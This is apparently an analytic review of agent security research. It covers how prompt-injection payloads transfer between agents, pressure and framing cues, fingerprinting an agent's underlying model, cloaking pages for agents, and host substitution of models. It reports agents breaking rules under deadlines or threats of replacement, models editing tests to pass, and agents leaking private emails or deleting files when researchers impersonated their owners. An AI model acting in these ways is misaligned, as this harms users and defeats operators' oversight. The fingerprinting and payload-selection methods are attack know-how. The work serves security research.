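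The size of the overlap is more informative. Both models failed on 71 combinations, about twice the 35 expected if their failures were unrelated. Some of the excess comes from the buttons, which made attacks easier on both models. If half the combinations used buttons, this alone would raise the expected overlap to about 47. The rest could come from particular wording that both models are vulnerable to, or from tasks and locations that made some attacks easy on any model.

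### Framing an injected instruction

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* includes a small experiment on how the framing of an injected instruction affects GPT-4o-mini. The requested action was always the same, and the instruction appeared in the result of the first tool the agent called. The agent obeyed in 5 of 20 trials when the instruction was plain, 11 when it seemed to help the user, 12 when it claimed authority and 15 when it assigned the agent a new role.

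The paper compares each framing only with authority, so it doesn't test the largest gap, between the assigned role and the plain instruction. Fisher's exact test, which the paper uses for its other comparisons, gives a p-value of about 0.004 for this gap. That would remain significant after correcting for all six possible comparisons, so some framings probably do work better than a plain request on this model. It is less clear whether the assigned role counts as a social cue, since it also presents the action as compulsory.

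A quarter of the plain instructions, which used no rhetoric, also worked. The same payloads with the authority framing never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5. In 9 of its 20 trials with the payload in the first tool's result, the model called no tools, so it never received the payload. In the other 11, it called at least one tool but didn't take the injected action.

Whether an agent reads the payload can matter more than how the payload is framed. The authority version succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 12 of 20 trials when it was in the first tool's result, 4 of 20 when it was in the second and 2 of 20 when it was in the third. Most of the drop occurred because the agent finished its work before reaching the payload. In trials where it did reach the payload, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18, 4 of 7 and 2 of 7 respectively. Raising the turn limit from three to seven made almost no difference.

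### Deadlines and pressure at work

Agents also face pressure when no one is attacking them, since real users have deadlines and budgets. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave 12 models a task with two tools, a safe one and one that did the same job in a harmful way. The instructions forbade using the harmful tool and explained the consequences. The safe tool always returned an error, so an agent could finish the task only by breaking the rule.

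If the agent did not use the forbidden tool, it received up to 12 increasingly intense messages. The six kinds of pressure included time, money, scarce resources and threats to replace the agent, and all six had an effect. The senders also became more senior, from automated systems to senior executives. On average, models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9% by the end. The final figures ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

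These figures combine the effects of pressure and repetition. The baseline covers only the first round, while the final figure counts a violation in any of up to 13 rounds. GPT-4o broke the rule in 4.7% of scenarios in the first round and in 46.1% by the end. Even if pressure had no effect, a model with a constant 4.7% chance of breaking the rule in each round would reach 46.5% after 13 rounds.

Pressure may still have contributed, since more than 90% of GPT-4o's violations came immediately after a new message. But a neutral reminder might have had the same effect, and testing that would require a comparison group that received the same number of messages without the pressure. The messages also combined urgency with rising authority, so the benchmark can't separate the effects of those two cues.

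*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested a setup close to the purchasing agent described earlier. Twelve models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5, acted as a company's purchasing assistant in a simulated workplace chat. The system prompt mentioned an environmental regulation that favoured certified suppliers, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. An employee then asked for a purchase and used one of nine pressure tactics.

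A deadline was the most effective tactic at getting models to break the rule. When the prompt described the regulation in neutral terms and said that audits were unlikely, each of the 12 models followed the rule in at most 9% of trials under time pressure, and ten never followed it. Claims of authority were less reliable. When the employee simply claimed the right to decide, GPT-OSS-120B still followed the rule in 67% of trials, compared with 9% under a deadline. Qwen 3.5 Flash followed it in 12% of trials after that claim and in none under a deadline.

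With the same wording but no pressure, Grok followed the rule in only 8% of trials and Gemini in 10%, so a fall to zero is a small change for them. Nemotron 3 Super fell much further, from 50% to zero. With about 25 trials in each condition, each rate is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way.

The list of suppliers could also explain the effect of deadlines. Uncertified suppliers delivered in two or three days and certified ones took seven or eight, so an agent given a deadline had reason to think the certified goods might arrive too late. Breaking the law would still be wrong, but the deadline made it harder to obey the law and get the goods on time, as well as making the request sound more urgent. If every supplier delivered in two days, any remaining effect would be better evidence that urgency itself sways the agent.

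*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested models from the second half of 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. In one experiment, five models each worked on 20 small programming tasks. In every task, one of the five tests contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass them all only by cheating. It could edit the tests or write code that treated the contradictory case as an exception. Some prompts added a history of repeated failure or a threat of shutdown.

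The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Pressure had no statistically significant effect once Ozer and Nti corrected for the number of tests they ran, and neither did a notice that a human would review every change. A change is hard to detect in models that never cheat or nearly always do, and each model made only 40 attempts at each level of pressure. The experiment therefore can't rule out a modest effect, but it shows no sign of the collapse that Okamoto and colleagues found with deadlines.

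Pressure did affect what the same models said they would do. Ozer and Nti presented seven models with 1,400 workplace dilemmas, each with an honest option and a shortcut. Each step up in pressure raised the odds of choosing the shortcut by 40%. But the models chose it just 65 times, and 64 of those choices came from the 700 dilemmas in which the prompt told them to imagine having human impulses. In the other 700, where they answered as themselves, they chose it once. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut here, yet it cheated more than any other model in the main programming experiment, so an attacker who asked a model about its weaknesses could get a badly misleading answer.

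### Agents under pressure from people

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, file storage, long-term memory and access to a group chat. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, but other people could also talk to it.

Two leaks followed urgent requests. In the first, a researcher who did not own the agent accused it of violating privacy, said that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent supplied 124 records and then the contents of nine emails unrelated to the researcher. In the second, a researcher invented a project with an approaching deadline and obtained emails that contained a social security number and a bank account number. The agent had refused a direct request for the social security number, so asking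 for the whole email may have mattered more than the deadline, but the researchers did not try the same request without a deadline.

An agent had published researchers' names without permission, and one of them used guilt to pressure it into concessions, rejecting each remedy it offered and demanding more. The agent deleted names from its memory, showed the researcher its record of the changes and agreed to leave the chat server. It refused to erase its memory entirely, and it agreed to stay as soon as its owner intervened.

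In the most serious failure, a researcher impersonated an agent's owner by changing their display name to match the owner's. In the existing chat, the agent noticed that the account number was different and refused. But in a new private chat, where it had no record of the earlier exchange, it accepted the name and followed instructions to delete its files and hand over administrative access. After a later impersonation, an agent emailed its contacts a fabricated emergency message containing false accusations against a named person.

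The agents also resisted many attempts to manipulate them. One rejected more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands, and another wouldn't alter stored emails despite repeated arguments. Flattery did not persuade an agent to forge an email's sender. Both Claude agents refused to believe an emailed claim that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Shapira and colleagues considered this defence weak, because the agents checked the claim by sending a question to the account that the impostor had supposedly taken over.

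In another case, a researcher asked both Claude agents to move a file. The agents had the same owner and ran on the same model, but one refused and the other complied. The one that refused later warned the other that the request looked like manipulation, and they agreed to be more cautious. One trial of each isn't enough to explain the difference, but it shows that agents on the same model can respond differently to the same request from the same person.

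Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. The people talking to their agents could read each reply and change tactics. A payload in a web page can't adapt like this, so the same words would probably work less well in a document than they did in the successful conversations.

### Why a cue might work

Meincke and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is how developers train models. Human writing contains many examples of people deferring to experts, returning favours and treating relatives more leniently than strangers. A model that learns to predict such text may learn these responses along with the language. Developers then train it further on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer polite and cooperative replies. Both stages could make a model easier to persuade, although Meincke and colleagues say they don't know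 exactly why persuasion works.

Others emphasise the second stage. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) proposes that a strong directive to be helpful leads agents to put the task above safety rules when time, money or tools run short. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that training gives models two aims, obeying society's rules and satisfying the user, and that workplace pressure leads them to favour the user. In their experiments, 96% of the violations came with reasoning that mentioned the regulation. This suggests that the agents rarely overlooked the rule, but it doesn't show why they gave it so little weight.

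A model may respond to social cues without having any special weakness for social pressure, because a cue can change what a request plausibly means or which response is best. A question about chemistry is more likely to be legitimate if a famous chemist asks it, and a statement that a manager has approved a purchase is evidence that they did. A sensible assistant would take both into account, so a change in behaviour doesn't by itself show that the model is gullible.

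Several results fit this account. In Korgul and colleagues' benchmark, attacks succeeded more often when they were tailored to make the planted button look like a step in the user's task. Okamoto and colleagues found that news of another company being fined raised Grok's rule-following from 8% to 92%. This news is a social cue, but it is also useful information about the risk of a fine.

The clearest case is the programming experiment, in which Ozer and Nti added one sentence saying that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it. Cheating disappeared in all 280 attempts by seven models, which had apparently been treating the tests as the real requirement. Another of their experiments measured impatience by offering a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Adding a sentence about pressure made the models discount future money 2.8 times as steeply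 in a new conversation, and 12.6 times as steeply when it followed an earlier round of the same questions. The models may take being asked again under pressure as a sign that the questioner wants a different answer.

In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026), a GPT model and a DeepSeek model each complied in 60% of trials when the system prompt said that another agent's task had already been validated and approved. Making that one sentence more sceptical cut the rates to 13.3% for the GPT model and 23.3% for the DeepSeek model. The result is ambiguous because the models may have used the original statement as evidence of permission, which the sceptical version removed. The paper tested only one approval template and warns that other phrasings might have different effects.

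Other findings are hard to explain as reasonable inference. In the Wharton experiment, the reciprocity prompts differed only in how much trouble the user claimed to have taken over a favour, and the liking prompts added praise. Neither makes a dangerous request any safer, yet compliance rose by 7 points in each case. A countdown to a restart, which is no better a reason to help, added 9 points. The effect was larger in PropensityBench, where o4-mini's use of a forbidden tool rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when Sehwag and colleagues gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning about its consequences. The model seems to have relied heavily on the name, even though the warning contained all the information it needed.

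So both explanations are probably true of some cues. Praise and countdowns seem to have a modest effect that doesn't depend on the information they give about the request. Deadlines, approvals and claimed identities sometimes have much larger effects, but they usually give such information as well, and few of the experiments remove it.

An attacker can exploit a cue whether it works by itself or by giving the agent relevant information, because that information may be false. A purchasing agent that responds sensibly to real deadlines will still make a bad purchase if it believes an invented one. The distinction matters more for whether the attacker's measurements carry over to other agents. If praise works by itself, it may have a similar effect in many contexts. If a deadline works because one supplier delivers sooner, its effect on another agent depends on that agent's suppliers and task,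 which the attacker can't see from a private chat.

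## Can an outsider tell which model an agent runs on?

An attacker who has found a weakness in one model needs targets that run on the same model or a closely related one. Knowing the target's model also makes the attack easier to prepare. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) points out that an attacker who knows the model can test drafts of the attack on the model developer's service. The target's operator can't see these attempts or limit their number. If the developer has published the weights, the attacker can download them and study the model directly.

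Knowing which model an agent runs on helps an attacker more when payloads work less well on other models, and would not help if they worked equally well on every model. Suppose agents on four models visit a web page equally often, and each payload works 20% of the time on the model it was written for and 5% of the time on the other three. A page with one fixed payload works on 8.75% of visitors. A site that identifies the model correctly 94% of the time and serves the payload written for that model works on about 19%.

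### Public information and the model's own answer

Operators sometimes name the model they use. Even when they don't, an outsider can narrow the search, though not to a particular version, because Staufer and colleagues found only a small number of model families.

Asking an agent which model it runs on is not a reliable test. Pasquini and colleagues found that only a few of the models they tested could correctly state their own name or origin, and these usually gave the family without the version. Others named a competitor's model, usually because their training data included text from that model. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt.

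Newer models are no better at identifying themselves. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models to identify themselves ten times each, and only 20 of the 250 replies named the exact model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave its name as GPT-4o mini all ten times. A wrong answer this consistent is still a clue for anyone who has recorded how known models answer the same question.

### Identification from a model's answers

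LLMmap is named after Nmap, a network scanner that can identify a remote computer's operating system. Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions whose answers differ between models but stay much the same when a single model's system prompt and settings change. They chose eight from a pool of about 50 and trained a small neural network to predict the model from the answers.

The researchers trained and tested the network on simulated applications built on 42 model versions. The applications varied in system prompt and output randomness, and some also retrieved documents or reasoned step by step. The training and test sets shared no system prompts. The network identified the right version 95.3% of the time with eight questions and 90% with three. It did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with closely related ones, including another company's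 fine-tuned version. When the researchers left a model out of training and added only a sample of its answers afterwards, average accuracy was 81%.

A later method needs no neural network. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models everyday questions with one-word answers and recorded how often each model gave each answer. To identify an unknown model, Parikh calculates a score for every candidate *m*:

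score(*m*) = Σ log P(answer *i* | *m*)

The highest-scoring candidate is the model most likely to have given those answers. If one model gives a certain answer 80% of the time and another gives it 20% of the time, seeing that answer once favours the first model by 4 to 1. Five such answers favour it by about 1,000 to 1 if they are independent. With 40 answers, Parikh identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing.

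System prompts make identification harder. In a test on 14 of the models, 62 answers were enough to identify the model 98% of the time without a system prompt. Accuracy fell to 89% with a generic one-sentence prompt and 86% with one that gave the model a persona. Doubling the number of answers raised these figures to 94% and 91%. Real agents often have much longer instructions, so this was a mild test.

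### Identification through a harness

A website usually can't question the model behind a visiting agent, because it sees only the requests the harness sends. Yan and colleagues solved this by presenting multiple-choice questions as a verification step, like the puzzles websites use to check that a visitor is human. The questions have several reasonable answers, so an agent's choices reflect its model's preferences. When the team put ten such questions directly to 25 models, it identified the correct model 99.0% of the time.

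They then tested four widely used agents, running each on seven different models. They identified the model with 94.1% accuracy after ten answers and 99.7% after 30. No agent refused to answer or warned its user.

The harness still affected accuracy. After ten answers, Yan and colleagues identified Claude Sonnet 5 only 67% of the time in the agent OpenClaw, compared with 90% or more in the other three agents. OpenClaw adds a notice to the model that outside content is untrusted, and they suspect that this notice changed the model's choices. More answers largely closed the gap, with accuracy in OpenClaw reaching 96.5% after 30.

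The agent tests involved only seven models, and a real website would also be visited by agents running on models it has no record of. In a separate test with 20 known models and five unfamiliar ones, the method classed the unfamiliar models as unknown about 90% of the time and correctly identified the known ones about 95% of the time.

An agent's actions can identify its model too. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, gave coding agents small repair tasks. They recorded whether each agent tested its changes, how it handled a temporary failure and what it did when a test contradicted the instructions. Their method identified the right model out of 24 in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on which of three harnesses the agent used. LLMmap was right in 45% to 57% of cases in the same harnesses, so a method that works well in a chat application may work badly on agents.

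Wang and colleagues designed their method for customers who want to check what a supplier is selling them. The customer runs the harness, sees every action and collects reference data for that harness in advance. An attacker probing a stranger's agent has none of these advantages. The team also haven't tested agents that use different models for different steps.

Fine-tuned models are also hard to trace to their parent models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports an attempt to do this for 22 models with LLMmap, which ranked the right parent first in five cases and among the top three in 11.

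An outsider who correctly identifies the model *m* that an agent runs on still doesn't know the agent's harness *f*. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes identifying the underlying model from recognising that two conversations come from the same hidden configuration.

### How websites recognise agents

A website can often recognise an agent without asking it anything. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) lists the signs. Many agents send an identifying name with each request, and companies such as OpenAI publish details that make their agents easy to spot. Other agents leave traces of automation software, connect from data centres or fill in forms instantly. These signs usually reveal the product but not the model. A visitor called ChatGPT-User presumably runs on an OpenAI model, but the name doesn't show which one.

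A site that recognises an agent can show it a page that human visitors never see. This is called cloaking, and websites have long used it to deceive search engines. An attacker could use it to hide a payload from the agent's user and from security scanners. Zychlinski built a test site that showed people ordinary technical documentation but showed agents a request for a secret stored on the user's computer. The attack worked on the coding tool Cursor with all three models tried (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Zychlinski doesn't report the number of trials, so the result shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

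A site that combined cloaking with model identification could choose a payload for each visitor, as in the example with four models. Yan and colleagues warn of this but tested only the identification.

In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how often popular websites treat agents differently. They visited the 10,000 most popular sites as an ordinary browser and again under the name ChatGPT-User, and ignored differences that also appeared between two ordinary visits. For the supposed agent, 74% of sites returned the same page, 21% refused access and 5% returned a different page. Content written only for agents was rare. Some websites therefore already act on an agent's declared name, mostly by blocking it. Some of the refusals probably target impostors, since a genuine agent connecting from its company's published address received 77% of the pages denied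 to the imitation.

### Does one model name mean one model?

An attacker who learns the name of the target's model may still be probing different weights. When a model's weights are public, several companies may host it, and each can change how it runs.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check. The tester gives the same prompts to a hosted service and to a reference copy of the model, then measures how similar the completions are. If *p* and *p*′ are two completions from the reference copy, *q* and *q*′ are two from the service, and *k* counts the positions at which two completions match, the distance between the sources is

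*D* = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

where E means the average over many pairs. If the sources behave identically, completions from different sources match as often as completions from the same source, and *D* is zero. A statistical test then determines whether the measured distance is larger than chance would explain. In simulations with about ten completions per prompt, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting a change to the model.

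Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some as much as a completely different model would.

The test doesn't show what caused a difference. One common candidate is quantisation, storing the weights at lower precision to save memory and computing power. Quantised weights come from the same training but are no longer identical to the originals. A strong response tendency would probably remain after quantisation, but its exact rate might change. Gao and colleagues didn't measure response tendencies, so their results don't show whether this is true.

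Parikh used the one-word questions to audit 96 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes each request to one of several hosting companies. The answers from 92 services matched the advertised model. In a stricter comparison, 22 services answered differently from other hosts of the same model, though 18 of these still matched the advertised model better than any other. On this evidence, hosts usually serve the model they advertise, but about a fifth of the services run it in a way that changes its answers.

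Some of these differences come from settings rather than weights. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 of 15 hosts had the model reason before nearly every answer, while three never did. Billing records also suggest some hosts add their own text before the customer's message. An attacker using one of these hosts may have the same weights as the target but measure them under different conditions, much as if the two agents had different harnesses.

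Occasionally a service runs a different model from the one it advertises. One service sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave answers that matched Google's Gemma 4, and the number of tokens it billed for matched the way Gemma 4 divides text. Parikh concluded that it was Gemma 4. The host maintained that it was serving Meta's official release, and the service disappeared from OpenRouter within a week of Parikh's inquiry.

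Substitution seems to be more common among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 24 models sold by three such resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. Scores for harmful output ranged from slightly below the official model's to nearly double. An attacker or researcher who buys access this way could end up probing the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues found 187 academic papers that had used services of this kind.

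Routing can send requests for one model to two different models. On the day of the audit, Parikh sent ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick without choosing a host, and four went to the service that was apparently running Gemma 4. If that share held, and a deadline raised compliance by 20 points on Maverick but not on Gemma, a tester would measure a rise of 12 points. The target's requests could be mixed too. If OpenRouter chose a host independently for each request, an agent making five requests would have only an 8% chance of using Maverick for all of them.

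Developers can also update a model without announcing it. Measurements made before the update then describe weights that the target no longer uses. Gao and colleagues suggest repeating their test over time to detect this, but there is little evidence of how often it happens. Parikh retested 14 models after gaps of weeks to three months and found that a model's most common answer stayed the same for 89% of questions. Two smaller samples taken on a single day agreed on 84%, so the retest showed no sign of drift. But an update could leave these answers unchanged and still alter how the model responds to pressure.

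Mistral's own service for Mistral Small 3.2 resembled a later Mistral model in two of three tests. The company may have replaced the model, or a hidden prompt may have changed its answers, but Parikh couldn't tell which. The same uncertainty applies to the gap Leong found between two server configurations of GPT-4.1.

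## Why would copies with the same weights share a weakness?

Two instances with the same weights, settings and context have the same probability of giving any particular reply. If a payload works 30% of the time on the attacker's instance, it also works 30% of the time on any other instance with the same settings and context. But the calendar assistant and the purchasing agent never receive exactly the context that the attacker tested.

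Let *s*(*a*, *c*) be the chance that the model follows payload *a* when the rest of its context is *c*. This is the middle term in the earlier formula for P(harm). All copies with the same weights and settings have the same function *s*, so whether a payload transfers between them depends on how much *s* varies with *c*.

### Rounding errors

Identical copies given identical text can still produce different replies, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can therefore change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a service processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

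*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that a model's outputs differed across hardware and batch sizes even when it always chose the most probable next word. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical error can change which one the model chooses, and the replies may then diverge. In tests of OpenAI's service, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found that these divergences were sparse and concentrated at a few positions. They can still affect overall results, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites cases where a model's accuracy varied by double-digit percentages across repeated runs of the same tests.

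These errors matter less for transfer than they might seem to, because they depend largely on how busy a service is. Over many requests they act like extra randomness in every copy's replies, which *s* already averages over. Lasting differences, such as quantised weights or a host's hidden instructions, are a separate matter because they change the weights or the context.

### Splitting the success rate

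The success rate can be written as a sum:

*s*(*a*, *c*) = *μ* + *α*(*a*) + *β*(*c*) + *γ*(*a*, *c*)

Here *μ* is the average success rate over all the payloads and contexts of interest. The payload part, *α*, is this payload's average minus *μ*. The context part, *β*, is how much easier or harder this context makes attacks in general. The interaction part, *γ*, is what remains, and reflects how well this payload suits this context.

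Suppose an attacker has one payload based on a general tendency and another that the attacker refined in a private test setup. With these invented success rates, the overall average is 25%:

| Payload | Test setup | Calendar assistant | Purchasing agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 40% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Refined in the test setup | 60% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The refined payload's 60% result is the overall average of 25 points, minus 5 for the payload itself, plus 25 for an easy test setup and 15 for the fit between payload and setup. Only the overall average and the payload's own effect carry over to an unfamiliar agent, so the best forecast there is 20%. An attacker who had seen only the test results would choose the refined payload, which fails on both targets.

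More trials in the same setup wouldn't reveal the mistake. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, makes a similar split using generalizability theory, a branch of statistics about how far a score holds under other conditions. It points out that interactions with a given prompt and model stay the same from run to run, so agreement between runs shows only that the score is reliable for that prompt and model. Similarly, an attacker who tries a payload a thousand times in one setup can measure the sum of the parts very precisely but can't separate them.

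Testing in several contexts does help. Suppose the payload part has a standard deviation *σ*_α of 10 points and the interaction part has a standard deviation *σ*_γ of 20. After many trials in each of *k* contexts, the share of a payload's lead over the average payload that should persist in a new context is roughly

*σ*_α² / (*σ*_α² + *σ*_γ²/*k*)

With one context, the share is 20%, so a 30-point lead shrinks to 6 points elsewhere. With 16 contexts, the share is 80%, so 24 points remain. The formula leaves out the context part because that part raises or lowers every payload's score equally, but it matters if the attacker wants to know how often the payload will work.

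The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure success. Suppose two payloads work 80% and 20% of the time in one context, and a second context divides their odds of success by four. Their success rates fall to 50% and about 6%, drops of 30 and 14 points. This is an interaction in percentage points but not in odds. The first payload is still the better one in the second context, so an interaction doesn't always mean that the attacker has chosen badly.

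### Why a general tendency should carry over better

To measure a response tendency properly, a tester averages over many wordings and contexts, so accidental fits between one wording and one context mostly cancel out. A search that keeps rewriting a payload in a single setup selects for those fits. With the standard deviations above, about four-fifths of the winning payload's lead would come from its fit with that setup.

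This advantage depends on the contexts tested. A tendency averaged over a thousand private chats may not hold in agents that read the payload as part of a document. Fitting the payload closely to the target's context can also help an attacker who can guess that context, as Korgul and colleagues found when they tailored payloads to the user's request. An attacker aiming at one well-known product might therefore prefer a tailored payload, while one writing for strangers' agents has to rely mainly on the payload part. Agents that share this part will also tend to fail together.

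### Why the best result in testing is misleading

An attacker who tries many payloads and keeps the best will usually overestimate it, even before the context changes. Suppose 100 payloads each truly work 5% of the time, and the attacker tries each one 20 times. The chance that a given payload succeeds at least four times, for a measured rate of 20% or more, is about 1.6%. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

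1 − (1 − 0.016)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

The top score averages about 20%, four times the true rate of 5%. In 20 new trials, the top scorer would have a 36% chance of failing every time.

Real payloads differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average, but its score is still too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the expected error, which Smith and Winkler called the optimizer's curse in 2006. Leaving aside errors that all candidates share, the winner's score is too high by

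(1 − *h*²) × *σ* × *κ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured scores, *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and *κ* is the number of standard deviations by which the best of the group should exceed the average. For 100 candidates, *κ* is about 2.5.

If true success rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the attacker again tries each payload 20 times, only about 24% of the variance in scores comes from real differences between payloads. The top-scoring payload will score about 46% but truly work about 26% of the time in the test setup. If half of the real variation comes from how well payloads fit that setup, the top scorer's expected success rate in another context of average difficulty is about 23%. Retesting it on the attacker's own copy would reveal the drop from 46% to 26%, but not the further drop to 23%.

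Revising a payload step by step causes a similar problem. Suppose a revision lowers the success rate by 5 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The revision will still look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear to add 2.6 points on average. An attacker who keeps every apparent improvement will therefore keep some changes that lower the success rate. Large effects are harder to mistake, and the message that Leong's program found did even better on new tasks than it had during the search.

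Researchers can make the same mistake when they measure transfer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons between attack success rates are "apples-to-oranges". One example would be comparing the winning payload's score from the search with its success rate on another agent. In the example with 100 equal payloads, the rate would fall from 20% to 5% even if transfer were perfect, and the fall could be mistaken for poor transfer. A fair test needs new trials of the payload on both agents.

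### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

Machine-learning researchers first studied transfer with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. They found that an image altered to fool one neural network often fooled others, including networks trained on different images.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used handwritten digits to measure how often images altered to fool one model also fool another. They divided the training images into five separate sets and trained a model on each set with each of five machine-learning techniques. Images altered to fool one logistic regression model, a simple statistical classifier, also fooled the other logistic regression models more than 94% of the time. For neural networks, the figure was at least 49%. Transfer between techniques varied much more, with neural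 networks misclassifying between 0.8% and 38% of the images made to fool other kinds of model.

They also attacked commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They used 800 queries to each to train a substitute model, then altered images to fool the substitute. The Amazon classifier misclassified 96% of the altered images and the Google classifier 89%.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues examined why an input that fools one model can also fool another. They attributed this to the models' boundaries between categories, which lie close together even when the models are trained separately. They also constructed cases in which this transfer doesn't occur, so a shared task alone doesn't guarantee it.

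All of this work concerns transfer between models with different weights. There was little to test with identical weights, because an attacker who controls the image controls an image classifier's entire input, and a copy given the same image will almost always make the same mistake. Someone who plants text for an agent controls only part of its context, and the rest differs from one agent to the next. High transfer rates between classifiers therefore don't show that a payload will work on another agent, even one with the same weights.

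### A Go program with a fixed weakness

KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, is a closer comparison. Anyone can run a copy and study how it plays. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network about any position but couldn't read its weights.

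The opponent won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. At ten million steps per move, the opponent still won 36 of 50 games. The opponent was a poor Go player that lost to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

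A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from records of these games. Playing without a computer's help, the expert won more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot that someone else was running on a public server. The team had found the weakness in its own copy of KataGo, although the two copies may not have used the same version of the network.

The trained opponent did much worse against other Go programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but the expert beat Leela Zero using the same idea. This fits the expectation that a general weakness carries over better than an attack fitted to one target. However, the comparison isn't a clean test, because the expert could adapt to Leela Zero during the game, while the trained opponent planned its moves as if it were still facing KataGo.

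Go also gives an attacker more control than a web page does. Games normally start from the same empty board, and the attacker makes half the moves and sees every reply. The closest equivalent in Go to changing the harness is changing KataGo's search budget. Raising that budget made the attack less reliable but didn't stop it.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions that contained the ring. The original attack soon stopped working against newer networks. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further against the improved program, and the opponent won 47% of games at 4,096 steps per move.

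Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each time training new opponents against the defended program. These are the results with 65,536 steps of search per move:

| Defence | Games won by the new opponent |
|---|---|
| KataGo's continued training on known attacks, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
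| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. Another opponent won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defence at 512 steps per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but that none of the three defences withstood an attacker who could keep training. Most of the reliable new attacks still exploited a ring of stones. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer made the same point about two of the variants. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training against particular blind spots continued through 2025.

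A payload on a web page is also fixed once the attacker publishes it, so an update to the model may stop it from working. If the underlying weakness survives the update, as it did in KataGo, an attacker with access to the updated model can look for another payload that exploits it.

### How large are the context and interaction parts?

Identical weights guarantee that agents share *s*, but they don't determine how much *s* varies with context. An attacker's results from one private chat are a good guide to every agent on the model if the context and interaction parts are small, but may reveal little about anyone else's agent if those parts are large.

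Factors other than the weights also seem to affect whether an attack succeeds. In *Where You Inject Matters* (2026), moving the same attack text from a random location to one chosen using earlier results raised its success rate against GPT-4o from 25.6% to 34.7% in one test and from 38.8% to 77.1% in another. The user's wording may also matter. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a terse, indirect request to a coding agent lowered the odds of a successful attack by about 29% compared with the standard wording, though typing errors made no clear difference.

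Interactions can be large in other measurements. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed the safety scores of five models across four harnesses and four benchmarks. About 59% of the random variance came from the interaction between model and benchmark, so the models' ranking depended heavily on the benchmark used. The ranking's estimated reliability was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with so few models the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88.

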